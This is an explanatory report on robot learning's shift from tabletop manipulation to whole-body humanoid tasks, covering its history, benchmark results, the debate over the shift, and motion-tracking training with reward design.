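# Robotics as a frontier of AI progress and the shift from tabletop to whole-body tasks

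## What tabletop and whole-body robot tasks are

Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered object that senses itself or its surroundings and acts physically on the world. In robot learning, engineers train a machine's behaviour from data instead of writing out each movement by hand. The field developed around tabletop manipulation, in which one or two arms on a fixed base handle objects within reach. Since about 2024, more of the field has turned to whole-body tasks, in which legs or a moving base, torso, arms and hands must all act together. Many of these tasks also involve loco-manipulation, which means moving through a space and handling objects as parts of one action. AI forecasters care about the difference because most physical work does not happen within reach of one table.

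### Folding a towel at a table

In one tabletop task, a pair of robot arms folds a towel. Cameras above the table and on the wrists show the cloth, and the grippers pinch two corners, lift, fold and smooth it. This is already difficult. *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, by the US humanoid robot maker Figure, explains that a towel has no fixed shape to memorise and no single right place to grasp it, and that a small slip of one finger can bunch the cloth or drop it. Robots can still do the task well when the items are all alike. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, cites a system that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success.

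The policy is the software that turns images and joint readings into the robot's next movement. *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes it as π(a|s), the probability that the robot takes action a in state s. Here the state is roughly what the cameras and joint sensors show, and an action is a small change in the position of the joints or the gripper. The policy runs many times a second until the towel is folded.

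The number of values in an action depends on the robot's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move. This is roughly the number of powered joints. A standard laboratory arm, Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3* (2026), has seven, with a reach of 855 millimetres and a payload of 3 kilograms. Six numbers specify the hand's position and orientation, so a seventh joint lets the elbow swing while the hand stays still. A robot's joints, hands and sensors make up its embodiment. A policy trained on one embodiment may not work on another, because the same command moves a different body differently.

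Most towel-folding policies come from imitation learning. A person controls the arms remotely (teleoperation) and folds many towels while a computer records the images and commands. Training then adjusts the policy until its output matches what the person did in the same situation. This method requires examples of good folds, but nobody has to define what a good fold is. However, the recordings take people a lot of time to make, and as Yuan and colleagues note, the policy often reproduces the demonstrator's habits and limits.

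Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which build on a model already trained on images and text. A VLA takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. Google DeepMind introduced this type of model in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). The prior training is useful because the model has already learned something about the words "fold the blue towel" before anyone records a demonstration of folding.

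### The same towel, from basket to cupboard

Now suppose the robot starts at the door. It has to find the laundry basket, walk to it, bend down, take out the towel, straighten up, carry the towel to a surface, fold it, and put it away in a cupboard. Researchers have tested humanoids on several parts of this chore. In *HumanoidExo* (2025), a humanoid squats, moves clothes from a basket into a washing machine on its right until the basket is empty, and stands up again. After training on 200 teleoperated demonstrations, it succeeded in 80% of trials, both with clothes it had seen in training and with new ones. *HAF-VLA* (2026) tests a humanoid on two tasks. In one, it gathers scattered clothes from a bed and loads them into a washing machine. In the other, it takes a garment off a drying rod and hangs it in a wardrobe.

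Copying a person works less well for balance, because the robot's weight, joints and motors are not the person's. Engineers therefore lean on reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. A reward r marks each state as better or worse (upright is good, fallen is bad), and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$J_\pi = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t)\right]$$

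The discount γ, a number below one, makes rewards further in the future count for less. Almost all of the robot's falls during training happen in simulation. Training usually produces a whole-body controller, a fast low-level policy that keeps the robot balanced while it follows commanded movements.

A complete system then stacks policies that run at different speeds. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers: a slow one that interprets the scene and the instruction, a second that sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a whole-body controller that turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second. The tabletop towel task doesn't need anything like the whole-body controller.

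### Why the moving version is harder

The Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid common in research, has 29 joints, not counting fingers, in the version that most of these experiments use. Unitree's *G1 Brochure* (2025) lists six for each leg (three at the hip, one at the knee, two at the ankle) and up to seven for each arm, which leaves three for the waist. The robot's trunk can also shift in three directions and rotate in three, but no motor drives these six motions directly. They happen only because the feet or hands push on something. Control engineers call such a robot underactuated. The Franka arm has no equivalent motions because the table holds its base.

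More joints also give a robot more ways to do the same task, and some of them make it fall. In *HuMI* (2026), researchers had a humanoid drop onto its right knee, grasp a ring on the ground and lift it. It succeeded in 17 of 20 trials. When they commanded only the path of the hands and left the rest of the body to the controller, it succeeded in 0 of 10. The path of the hands doesn't specify that the robot should kneel. But hand targets are sometimes enough. In *Learning Holistic Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation with a Bipedal Mobile Manipulator* (2026), a two-legged robot's controller received targets for the hand and worked out the posture and footing itself. It reached a much larger vertical range than a conventional controller did, with less wobble near the limits. The robots and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but in both cases some part of the system has to determine what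 the other joints do.

Small errors also put the hand further off target in whole-body tasks. If the first joint of a Franka arm at full stretch is off by one degree, the gripper misses by about 15 millimetres. Mounting that arm on a torso and a moving base adds error from each. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) tested this on a robot with a mobile base, torso and two arms, comparing policies that command joint angles with policies that command the position of the hand. The two did about equally well with the torso still, but the hand-position policies did better when the base, torso and arms all had to move. The paper attributes the gap to error building up along the chain of joints.

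A standing robot can also fall. If it is modelled as a weight 70 centimetres above its ankles, an uncorrected lean of half a degree grows to about ten degrees within one second, and the robot hits the floor moments later. A tabletop arm that stops halfway through a fold stays where it is, so timing matters much more for a humanoid. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested language models from the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere on both a fixed Franka arm and a simulated G1 humanoid. Controlling the legged robots in real time would take roughly 83 commands a second. The models managed one every two and a half to five seconds, so the researchers paused the simulator between commands, which is impossible with a real humanoid. They judged the gap between paused and real-time performance to be much smaller for the fixed arm.

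Mistakes at a table can do harm too. Ryan Julian, a robotics researcher formerly at Google DeepMind, points out in ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming* that a robot that knocks a cup off a table and can't retrieve it has no way to undo the mistake. But a fixed arm can usually try the towel again, while a whole-body robot that falls over can't simply try again and can endanger people nearby. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have watched humanoids flail violently as they lose their balance.

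Touching things makes it harder for a humanoid robot to balance. *Brace Yourself* explains that the robot has a floating base, meaning one that isn't fixed to the ground, so force at its hands affects the balance of its whole body.

 The remedy that gives *Brace Yourself* (2026) its title is the one people use, a steadying contact with something nearby. The size of the effect follows from simple statics. When a robot of mass m pulls on something with horizontal force F at height h, the point under its feet where the ground pushes back shifts by

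$$\Delta x = \frac{F h}{m g}$$

where g is the acceleration of gravity. A 35-kilogram robot that tugs a sticky drawer with 20 newtons, one metre up, shifts that point by about six centimetres. If its feet extend twelve centimetres past the ankle, half the margin is gone. With a fixed arm, the same tug goes into the table.

Current training methods don't teach robots to control force well. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, acknowledged to Quanta Magazine that vision-language-action models (VLAs) basically learn to move between poses. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the robot maker Boston Dynamics, added that video and human demonstrations lack many of the signals that force control needs. One workaround is to move slowly, which is partly why Boston Dynamics' Atlas humanoid is slow when it grasps car parts but moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor.

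Finally, a camera above a table has a fixed view, while a walking robot's view changes with every step, and the thing it needs next may be behind it. In *HoMMI* (2026), a robot picks up a cloth with both hands, looks for a bin, goes to it, bends and drops the cloth in. The full system looked sideways until it found the bin. A version with cameras only on the wrists kept turning to the same side wherever the bin stood, because the bin was not in view when it had to choose which way to turn.

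### Whole-body, legged and humanoid

"Whole-body" describes a task, while "legged" and "humanoid" describe a machine. Much writing about robots confuses the two, which makes the evidence harder to interpret.

The robot in *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* sorts objects at ground level by coordinating its base, torso and arms, which makes this a whole-body task even though the robot has no legs. In a test of whole-body coordination, it succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with one way of representing its movements and in 16 with another. A wheeled robot like this still has a long chain of joints and a moving camera, but it avoids most of the balance problem. However, its base needs open floor to drive and turn, which a cluttered bedroom may not have, as the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn notes in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.

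A robot with legs isn't necessarily a humanoid, either. The two-legged robot that found its own posture is a mobile manipulator, and its operators steered it as it wiped a blackboard. A four-legged robot that walks through a maze doesn't handle objects.

A humanoid can also do tabletop work. Figure's first Helix model controlled only the robot's upper body, so its towel folding counts as tabletop manipulation. Helix 02 extended control to the legs a year later. The argument for the human shape is that people built homes and workplaces around it, but the Stanford Emerging Technology Review observes that other robots handle materials or do repetitive assembly more effectively, without the cost and complexity of a humanoid.

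### Why forecasters single robotics out

Julian notes that a language model can explain how to bake a cake but cannot bake one. Even very capable software needs a machine to do physical work, so how much of the economy AI can change, and when, depends heavily on when capable robots arrive. Julian expects the largest effects in home, office and service work, where productivity has been hard to raise.

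Another reason to treat robotics separately is that its training data is harder to get. Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts the largest robot datasets at about a million episodes, each a record of one task from start to finish. These counts aren't directly comparable, since an episode holds far more than a token does, but there is no collection of robot movements to download that compares with the text on the internet.

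The oldest reason is Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He explained this by evolution. The sensory and motor parts of the brain encode a billion years of experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this account, walking feels easier to people than reasoning because evolution has made them far better at it.

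In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that the pattern comes from which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and machines, like judging how bright an image is, and plenty are hard for both, like predicting stock prices. If researchers ignore both groups, the only tasks left are those that are hard for one and easy for the other. He adds that computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012. This last point seems the most damaging, because it suggests that the paradox may describe AI quite well in a given year without helping anyone predict when that will change.

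The description fits in 2026. OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers whose firm had ordered them to double their output with AI. They proposed twice as many code changes, and the share later reverted did not rise. Meanwhile, Figure's newest model completed household chores in 237 of 420 attempts (56%) in homes it had not seen, the Chinese news portal ifeng reported in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, answered "Not reliably" when Quanta Magazine asked whether the robot could handle any stairs or doorway.

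### What "general-purpose" would require

A general-purpose robot would have to succeed with things that were not in its training data, which roboticists call transfer. It might face new places, new objects or new tasks, and success with one kind does not imply success with the others. A "zero-shot" test is one without any training on the thing that is new, so the term is ambiguous unless someone specifies what was new. In Figure's trial, the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new, but the company had already trained the robot on tidying, bed-making and towel-folding in other places.

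The ability to do new tasks is the furthest off. Julian's example is a robot that already makes coffee and sorts warehouse goods, and can then assemble IKEA furniture it has never seen when someone asks. He guessed that such a robot is 10 to 20 years away. He also described a weaker version, in which a business trains a robot for a new job with a week to a month of data collection. That robot would not be strictly general-purpose, but it could still make automation much cheaper.

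Speed matters less in a home than in a factory because a home robot can work while people are out. Cost matters in both. Reliability is the hardest requirement to meet because chores involve many steps. In Helix 02's dishwasher demonstration, the robot performs 61 actions over four minutes. If each action succeeded 99% of the time, independently and with no retries, the robot would complete the whole chore only 54% of the time. Reaching 90% would require a success rate of about 99.8% per action. Real robots can recover from some errors, such as dropping a spoon, so this estimate is too pessimistic for those, but it is about right for a fall.

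## How robot learning moved from fixed arms to whole bodies

Until about 2024, research on teaching robot arms to handle objects on a table or counter was mostly separate from research on teaching legged robots to stay upright and get around. A robot that walks to a dishwasher and unloads it draws on both. Results from before 2025 help explain where current methods came from, but their success rates are a poor guide to what robots can do in late 2026.

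### Arms learn to handle objects, 2016 to 2024

Google ran one of the largest early experiments. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning*, Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had between 6 and 14 robot arms make more than 800,000 attempts to grasp objects in bins over two months. Each arm moved its gripper, closed it and recorded whether it had caught anything, so people didn't need to demonstrate grasps or label images. A neural network learned from these records to estimate the chance that a given movement would end in a grasp.

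To pick something up, the robot drew 64 candidate movements at random, kept the six it estimated to be best, and drew 64 more close to those. After three rounds, it made the best movement it had found. It repeated this two to five times a second, so it could correct itself when an object shifted.

The arms learned a single skill, pinching objects from above. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) applied reinforcement learning to over 580,000 real grasps and reached 96% success on objects new to the robot. That was a strong result for grasping, but it took more than half a million attempts to learn one skill, and a useful robot needs hundreds of skills.

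Google's next landmark, *RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022), used demonstrations instead. People steered 13 robots around office kitchens over 17 months and recorded about 130,000 episodes. The resulting policy carried out over 700 instructions, such as picking up a can or opening a drawer, with 97% success. It did 25% better than the next best method on new instructions.

RT-1's robot had one arm on a wheeled base, and its policy could output seven numbers for the arm and three for the base. A further output switched between moving the arm, moving the base and stopping, so the robot never moved both at once. It drove up to a counter and then behaved like a tabletop arm. Some robots therefore had wheels years before the usual date given for leaving the table, around 2024, but they lacked coordination between arm and base.

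*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) used similar robot data to RT-1 but started with a vision-language model trained on web data, with up to 55 billion parameters. The model learned to write robot movements as sequences of whole numbers, the same way it writes words, which made it the first vision-language-action model (VLA). Over about 6,000 trials, RT-2 did roughly as well as RT-1 on familiar tasks and about twice as well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places. On instructions that needed knowledge from the web, such as moving a can to the person with glasses, its best version succeeded more than three times as often as RT-1.

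However, RT-2 learned no physical skills from the web data beyond those in the robot recordings, and it controlled only the arm. The largest version issued just one to three commands a second, which is tolerable for an arm at a counter but far too slow to keep a walking robot upright.

Collecting demonstrations was still expensive. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALOHA, a less expensive two-armed tabletop system that cost under $20,000. A person moves two small arms by hand, and two larger arms copy them joint by joint. About ten minutes of recordings (50 demonstrations) per task were enough for 80–90% success on tasks such as slotting in a battery or opening a small condiment cup. These tasks fail if the gripper is off by millimetres, and the arms were accurate only to 5–8 millimetres, so the policy had to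 use camera images to correct its movements.

ALOHA's main contribution to method was action chunking. Errors compound in imitation learning, because each small mistake puts the robot in a situation a little less like anything in the demonstrations. The ALOHA policy predicts the next k actions together:

$$\pi_\theta(a_{t:t+k} \mid s_t)$$

Here s is what the robot senses at time t, and the a's are its joint targets for the next k steps. With chunks of 100 steps, a 1,000-step task takes about ten decisions, which leaves fewer chances to drift. To avoid jerks between chunks, the full method makes a new prediction at every step and averages the predictions for the same moment. The humanoid in *HAF-VLA* still uses chunking, predicting 100 steps at a time and executing 40 before it predicts again.

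In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with over a million episodes from 22 types of robot. The Franka arm was the most common. To train one model on data from different robots, they reduced every action to seven numbers for the position, rotation and grip of one hand. A model with this output can't control a waist, a leg or even a second arm.

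Within those limits, pooling data helped laboratories that had little of their own. Across five small datasets, a model trained on the pooled data had a mean success rate 50% higher than the methods the laboratories had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, pooling made the same small model worse (73% success against 92% on Google's robot), and only a much larger model kept up.

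O'Neill and colleagues also tested whether Google's robot could do things that only a different arm, the WidowX, had demonstrated. Its success rate rose from 27% to 76% with the pooled data, but dropped to 43% when they removed the WidowX recordings. This is good evidence that skills can transfer between arms. They didn't test robots with very different sensors or ways of moving.

*π0* (2024), from the start-up Physical Intelligence, combined these ideas. The company started from PaliGemma, an existing vision-language model, and trained it on all of Open X-Embodiment plus its own recordings of 68 tasks on seven robot set-ups. After this pretraining, the model could do many things crudely. Fine-tuning on better recordings then prepared it for difficult jobs such as folding laundry. π0 produces movements by refining random noise into a smooth stretch of motion, a technique known as flow matching,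 instead of writing them as text as some earlier models had. Some of its harder tasks used a moving base, so researchers who had started with arms were already going beyond tabletop tasks.

### Legged robots learn to move, 2015 to 2024

In June 2015, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the finals of its Robotics Challenge for disaster-response robots. *NimbRo Rescue* (2018), a report by one of the teams, describes eight tasks, three mainly locomotion and five manipulation. DARPA had cut the number and difficulty of the tasks shortly before. The team's robot, Momaro, had legs that could both step and drive. At the finals, it got out of a car. In an earlier laboratory test, it stepped over a wooden bar by playing back a fixed sequence of movements. Robots of this period handled objects, but mostly without using learning.

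Atlas and other humanoids of the time relied on model-based control, as Yuan and colleagues explain in their survey. Engineers described the robot's physics in equations. A planner worked out how the robot's weight should shift over the next moments, and a second program repeatedly solved for the joint commands to follow that plan. The robots walked steadily, but each new behaviour took a lot of hand-tuning, and a small push could still topple them.

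*Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) gives an unusually frank record of the robot's performance. Engineers timed 33 runs of a simulated bomb-response job on a course they knew. Valkyrie finished 19, fell in 10, and in the other four got its legs into a position it couldn't walk out of. Four of the 10 falls happened when it stubbed a toe on cinder blocks.

Falling was still normal several years later. *Team Northeastern's Approach to ANA XPRIZE Avatar Final Testing* (2023) reports that in the ANA Avatar XPRIZE, a contest for remotely operated robots, the only humanoids that stayed upright were those whose builders had replaced the legs with wheels. Those that fell couldn't recover without human help.

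The change came when researchers began to train controllers in simulation. Yuan and colleagues trace this approach to methods such as DeepMimic, in which a simulated character learns to reproduce recorded human motion. They also describe HoST, which taught a real humanoid to stand up from the ground in laboratories and outdoors.

Robots' movement has since improved enormously, but their useful work has not kept pace. In the June 2026 talk *Building General Humanoid Robots in the Physical World*, Jia, of the Chinese research institute BIGAI, presents a humanoid that does five one-legged front flips in a row. Jia also asks why there are so few "working" humanoids.

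### Arms get bodies, and humanoids get hands

In *Mobile ALOHA*, Fu, Zhao and Finn (2024) combined moving and handling by putting ALOHA on wheels. The operator is tied to the robot at the waist, holds the two small arms, and pushes or pulls it by walking. The computer records 14 numbers for the arms and grippers and two for the base. Because the policy outputs all 16 together, the robot can back away from a cabinet while it pulls the doors open, which RT-1's robot could not do.

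Few recordings of this kind existed, so Fu and colleagues mixed in 825 tabletop demonstrations of other tasks from the fixed version of ALOHA, entering zeros for the base's movements. With 50 new demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded over 80% of the time on jobs such as calling a lift, storing heavy pots and wiping up spilled wine. Including the tabletop demonstrations raised the success rate by an average of 34 percentage points. But Mobile ALOHA has no waist, and its grippers can't reach lower than 65 centimetres above the floor.

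Humanoids were harder to steer, because a bad command can tip them over. Tairan He's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Scalable Sim-to-Real Learning for General-Purpose Humanoid Skills* (2026), describes a series of systems that dealt with this problem. In H2O (2024), a full-sized humanoid followed a person's movements in real time, using a controller trained in simulation. OmniH2O (2024) added skilled use of the hands and more ways to steer. HumanPlus, a Stanford project from the same year, also had a humanoid copy a person in real time. HOVER then combined several ways of commanding the robot in a single controller. People could now use such systems to record whole-body demonstrations for imitation learning.

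*BEHAVIOR Robot Suite* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a wheeled robot, the Galaxea R1, with two arms on a four-joint torso that bends. The researchers first used a catalogue of 1,000 everyday activities to study where household objects are, and found that their heights cluster around 1.43, 0.94, 0.49 and 0.09 metres. Mobile ALOHA would not reach the two lower groups.

The R1 attempted five chores, including cleaning a toilet and taking out the rubbish, 15 times each in unmodified rooms. It completed 58% of attempts on average and 93% on its best chore. Two standard methods that predicted all 21 numbers of the action at once almost always failed on the full chores, except for putting items on shelves. This is surprising because predicting everything at once had worked well in Mobile ALOHA. The torso is a likely reason for the difference. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a 10-degree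 error at the R1's knee joint can move the hand by 14 centimetres, and the arms can't make up for it when their movements are predicted at the same moment.

Their policy therefore decides in order, starting from the floor:

$$p(a_{\text{base}}, a_{\text{torso}}, a_{\text{arms}} \mid o) = p(a_{\text{base}} \mid o)\; p(a_{\text{torso}} \mid a_{\text{base}}, o)\; p(a_{\text{arms}} \mid a_{\text{torso}}, a_{\text{base}}, o)$$

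where o is what the robot observes. The torso's movement takes the base's into account, and the arms' movement takes both into account. When Jiang and colleagues removed this ordering and left the rest alone, performance dropped by up to 53%. The ordered policy also had just one collision or motor failure in 75 trials, against 29 and 10 for the standard methods.

Collecting data also differed from tabletop work. Jiang and colleagues had ten people steer a simulated R1 with three devices. Before trying the devices, seven expected those that track the hands in space to be more intuitive than small replica arms with thumbsticks to control the body. Afterward, all ten preferred the replica arms. Nobody finished the whole task with an Apple Vision Pro headset, which moved the robot's base when the operator's head moved.

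VLAs for humanoids followed in 2025 and 2026, among them Figure's Helix and Helix 02. *HAF-VLA* starts from π0.5, the successor to π0, and applies much the same ordering to a robot with legs. It decides walking and head movements first, then the waist, then the arms and hands. With 120 demonstrations per task, Tian Gong humanoids scored 68.3% on average over six tasks, compared with 53.3% for π0.5 without the ordering and 25.6% for ALOHA's original method. The scores give credit for partial progress, so they are not success rates. In a separate box-carrying test, deciding the arm movements first cut the score from 86.7% to 60%. Each figure comes from only ten trials per task, but two teams with very different robots found that the same ordering helped, which makes the result more believable.

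Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) object in *MotionWAM* that most humanoid systems give the arms detailed commands but tell the legs only how fast to go and how high to stand, so the legs can do little except keep the robot balanced. MotionWAM is a world action model, a policy that builds on a video-prediction model to predict both what will happen next and what the robot should do. It issues one compact command for the whole body, which lets a Unitree G1 press a pedal or kick a ball. The team collected 200 demonstrations for each of nine tasks and ran 20 trials of each task. Overall success was over 30% higher than for VLAs trained on the same demonstrations.

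The success rates below cannot be compared because each team chose its own tasks and tested its own robot. The rows up to 2024 are historical background.

| Year | System | Source | Robot | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Google's grasping arms | Levine and colleagues | 6–14 fixed arms | Over 800,000 grasp attempts | Could grasp new objects from clutter |
| 2019 | Valkyrie | *Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* | NASA humanoid | None (model-based control) | 19 of 33 runs completed, 10 falls |
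| 2022 | RT-1 | Brohan and colleagues | One arm on a wheeled base | About 130,000 demonstrations | 97% on over 700 instructions |
| 2023 | RT-2 | Brohan and colleagues | One arm on a wheeled base | Similar robot data, plus web images and text | About twice RT-1's success with new objects and places |
| 2023 | ALOHA | Zhao and colleagues | Two fixed arms | 50 demonstrations per task | 80–90% on fine tasks such as slotting in a battery |
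| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment | O'Neill and colleagues | 22 types, mostly arms | Over 1 million episodes | 50% higher mean success on small datasets |
| 2024 | Mobile ALOHA | Fu and colleagues | Two arms on a wheeled base | 50 demonstrations per task, plus 825 from fixed arms | Over 80% on household tasks |
| 2025 | BEHAVIOR Robot Suite | Jiang and colleagues | Two arms and a bending torso on wheels | Teleoperated demonstrations | 58% on five chores |
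| 2026 | MotionWAM | Zheng and colleagues | Unitree G1 humanoid | 200 demonstrations per task, after pretraining on video and other G1 data | Over 30% higher success than VLAs on nine tasks |
| 2026 | HAF-VLA | *HAF-VLA* | Tian Gong humanoids | 120 demonstrations per task, on top of π0.5 | Average score of 68.3% on six tasks |

### Has the field really shifted?

Zheng and colleagues write that in recent years the field has moved from single arms at tables to humanoids that use their whole bodies. A few months later, in October 2026, *HAF-VLA* instead emphasized that most VLAs "still focus on tabletop tasks or mobile manipulators" and that researchers have not explored whole-body control of humanoids enough.

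Both remarks are single sentences in surveys of earlier work, and neither comes with a count of papers by robot type. Both teams were also presenting humanoid methods, which gave one a reason to describe humanoids as where the field has arrived and the other a reason to describe them as a gap to fill.

Zheng and colleagues weaken their claim a few lines later. They describe earlier world action models as confined to arms on fixed bases, and VLAs as typically limited to an arm and gripper. Yuan and colleagues made a similar observation in 2025, writing that most VLAs ran on stable platforms such as arms or wheeled humanoids. Jia says in a talk that policies for robots on mobile bases "work like magic", but that humanoids that do useful work are rare. Jia roughly estimates that half a million hours of data are available for manipulation and a thousand hours for whole-body movement, with a question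 mark after the second number.

*Embodied First Exam* (2026) sorts its cases by robot body, with 1,073 for humanoids, 972 for single arms and 791 for two arms. Together, the two arm categories well outnumber humanoids. But these are cases rather than papers, and the counts depend on what the compilers chose to include.

The two claims are compatible if one is about the newest work and the other is about most of the work. Learned whole-body manipulation was so rare before 2024 that Fu and colleagues knew of no convincing system for two-armed mobile robots. By 2026, different teams were comparing several existing models on humanoids, using suites of six and nine tasks. What researchers attempt has changed, but most of the data still comes from manipulation, and the evidence for a move to wheeled robots is stronger than the evidence for a move to legged ones. Yearly counts of papers by robot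 type would measure the size of the shift much better than remarks like these.

### Why it happened when it did

The likely causes appeared within a few years of one another, so they are hard to separate. Price is the easiest to document. Fu and colleagues named hardware as one of two obstacles to learning on two-armed mobile robots, since machines like the PR2 and TIAGo could cost over $200,000. Mobile ALOHA cost $32,000, including its battery and computer. Unitree has sold the basic G1 for about $13,500, less than the budget for the original tabletop ALOHA, but most experiments use the 29-joint version, which costs more. Lower prices explain why more laboratories could join in, but they wouldn't have stopped Valkyrie from falling.

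Fast simulators did more to address the problem of falling, and of all the causes of the shift, they have the strongest support. Yuan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often needs millions of interactions, and a real humanoid would break before completing that many. The newer humanoid systems depend directly on the results of training in simulation. MotionWAM and HAF-VLA both send their commands to existing whole-body controllers, so neither team had to solve balance from scratch.

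Pretrained models also help. In one of O'Neill and colleagues' comparisons, a five-billion-parameter model without web pretraining succeeded 0% of the time on skills from another robot and 1% of the time with unfamiliar objects and scenes. With pretraining, the same design reached 44% and 52%. But that test used an arm, and since pretraining improved tabletop robots as well, it can't explain why researchers moved on from them. It probably helps explain why humanoid teams need only one or two hundred demonstrations per task.

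Simulated humanoids could imitate recordings of human motion, which people can make without a robot. These recordings don't contain everything a robot needs, however. Jia reports that about 50 teleoperated demonstrations can be enough for some whole-body tasks, but that a policy for wiping a whiteboard failed however much data the team used. Jia's remedy was to control force as well as position. On four tasks with a four-legged robot and an arm, this raised success by about 39.5% over a standard imitation policy.

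Investment has grown very quickly. Dina (2026), in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*, reports that the maker of π0 was discussing a valuation of about $20 billion in October 2026, up from $11.5 billion earlier in the year. Skild AI, which also makes software for robots, was valued at $14 billion in January and said in September that its annualised revenue had passed $100 million. These valuations came after Mobile ALOHA and H2O, so investment on this scale can't have started the shift, though it is probably speeding it up. Investors aren't necessarily betting on humanoids, because Physical Intelligence designs its models to run on other companies' robots.

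The last cause is demand for robots that fit into places built for people, which is also Tairan He's case for humanoids. The household measurements by Jiang and colleagues support part of this, since a robot that can't bend can't reach much of what is in a home. But the R1, which has wheels, reaches from the floor to a height of two metres. Legs matter most on stairs and rough ground, since the R1 has only three centimetres of clearance under its base and Mobile ALOHA can't roll over obstacles more than one centimetre high.

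## How a whole-body robot is trained and controlled

A legged robot has to correct its balance many times a second while it reaches, lifts and carries. Most teams leave this to a whole-body controller, which follows commands from a larger, slower model that interprets the camera images and the instruction. The controller itself typically uses no camera, and engineers usually train it on recordings of people moving.

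### Learning to copy human movement

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by scoring its behavior, and engineers used to write a new scoring rule for each skill. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that this held humanoid controllers back, because a rule for walking forward is little help with dancing or getting up. Motion tracking gives the robot a single task, to reproduce a recorded movement without falling. Each frame of the recording supplies a target pose, so the same scoring rule works for a walk, a squat or a kick.

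Luo and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA started with about 700 hours of motion capture from actors who walked, danced, used tools and swung swords. In *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) took most of their motion data from ordinary video, which is more plentiful and varied. Reconstructing the body's movement from video introduces errors, so they also kept some motion capture, which is cleaner.

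The next step, retargeting, maps each recorded pose onto the robot's joints. The robot's limbs and joint limits differ from the actor's, so a careless mapping can put a foot through the floor or an arm through the chest. *Retargeting Matters* (2025) compares policies trained on the output of different retargeting methods. The policies could learn most movements with any of the methods, but feet below the ground, limbs that passed through each other and sudden jumps in speed made a few movements difficult or impossible to learn. *ReActor* (2026) includes physics in the mapping, which removes most of these faults, though a little foot sliding and floating remains.

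Teams also discard recordings of movements the robot can't reproduce. Luo and colleagues dropped movements such as climbing stairs and sitting down, which left 611 hours. *ALV* (2026), which draws on 2,530 hours of motion, uses a stricter filter. An existing controller performs every retargeted movement on a simulated robot, and the team keeps only the stretches where the robot stayed stable and close to the recording. The new model then learns from the simulated robot's movements rather than the person's.

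### The tracking reward

During training, a simulated robot attempts the movement and earns a reward at every step. For a single quantity, such as a joint angle, a typical reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{e^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where e is the gap between the robot and the recording, and σ sets how much error the engineers tolerate. A perfect match earns 1. With σ = 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), an error of 0.1 earns about 0.78, an error of 0.2 earns 0.37 and an error of 0.4 earns only 0.02. Beyond that the reward is so close to zero that a small improvement hardly changes it, so a robot that has strayed a long way gets almost no guidance from this term.

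One solution is to combine strict and lenient reward terms. Luo and colleagues add up seven tracking terms, including one for the positions of the main body parts, with a σ of 30 centimetres, and another for just the head, wrists and ankles, with a σ of 10 centimetres and twice the weight. If all these points are 20 centimetres off, the strict term falls to 0.02 of its maximum, but the lenient one is still at 0.64 of its maximum and rises as the robot gets closer. Penalties discourage jerky commands, unwanted contacts and joints at their limits.

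Another solution is to end a failing attempt early. Chen and colleagues do this as soon as the robot's pelvis is more than 25 centimetres from where it should be. The robot then loses all the reward it could have earned later, which is a heavy penalty for falling.

The policy doesn't command forces directly. It outputs a target angle for each joint, and a simple rule at each motor turns the target into a torque:

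$$\tau = K_p\,(q^{*} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here q* is the target angle, q is the actual angle and q̇ is the joint's speed. The two K's set the stiffness and damping. The joint behaves like a damped spring that pulls towards the target. To push harder on a door, the policy has to set a target further beyond the door's surface. This is one reason controlling force is harder for these robots than moving between poses.

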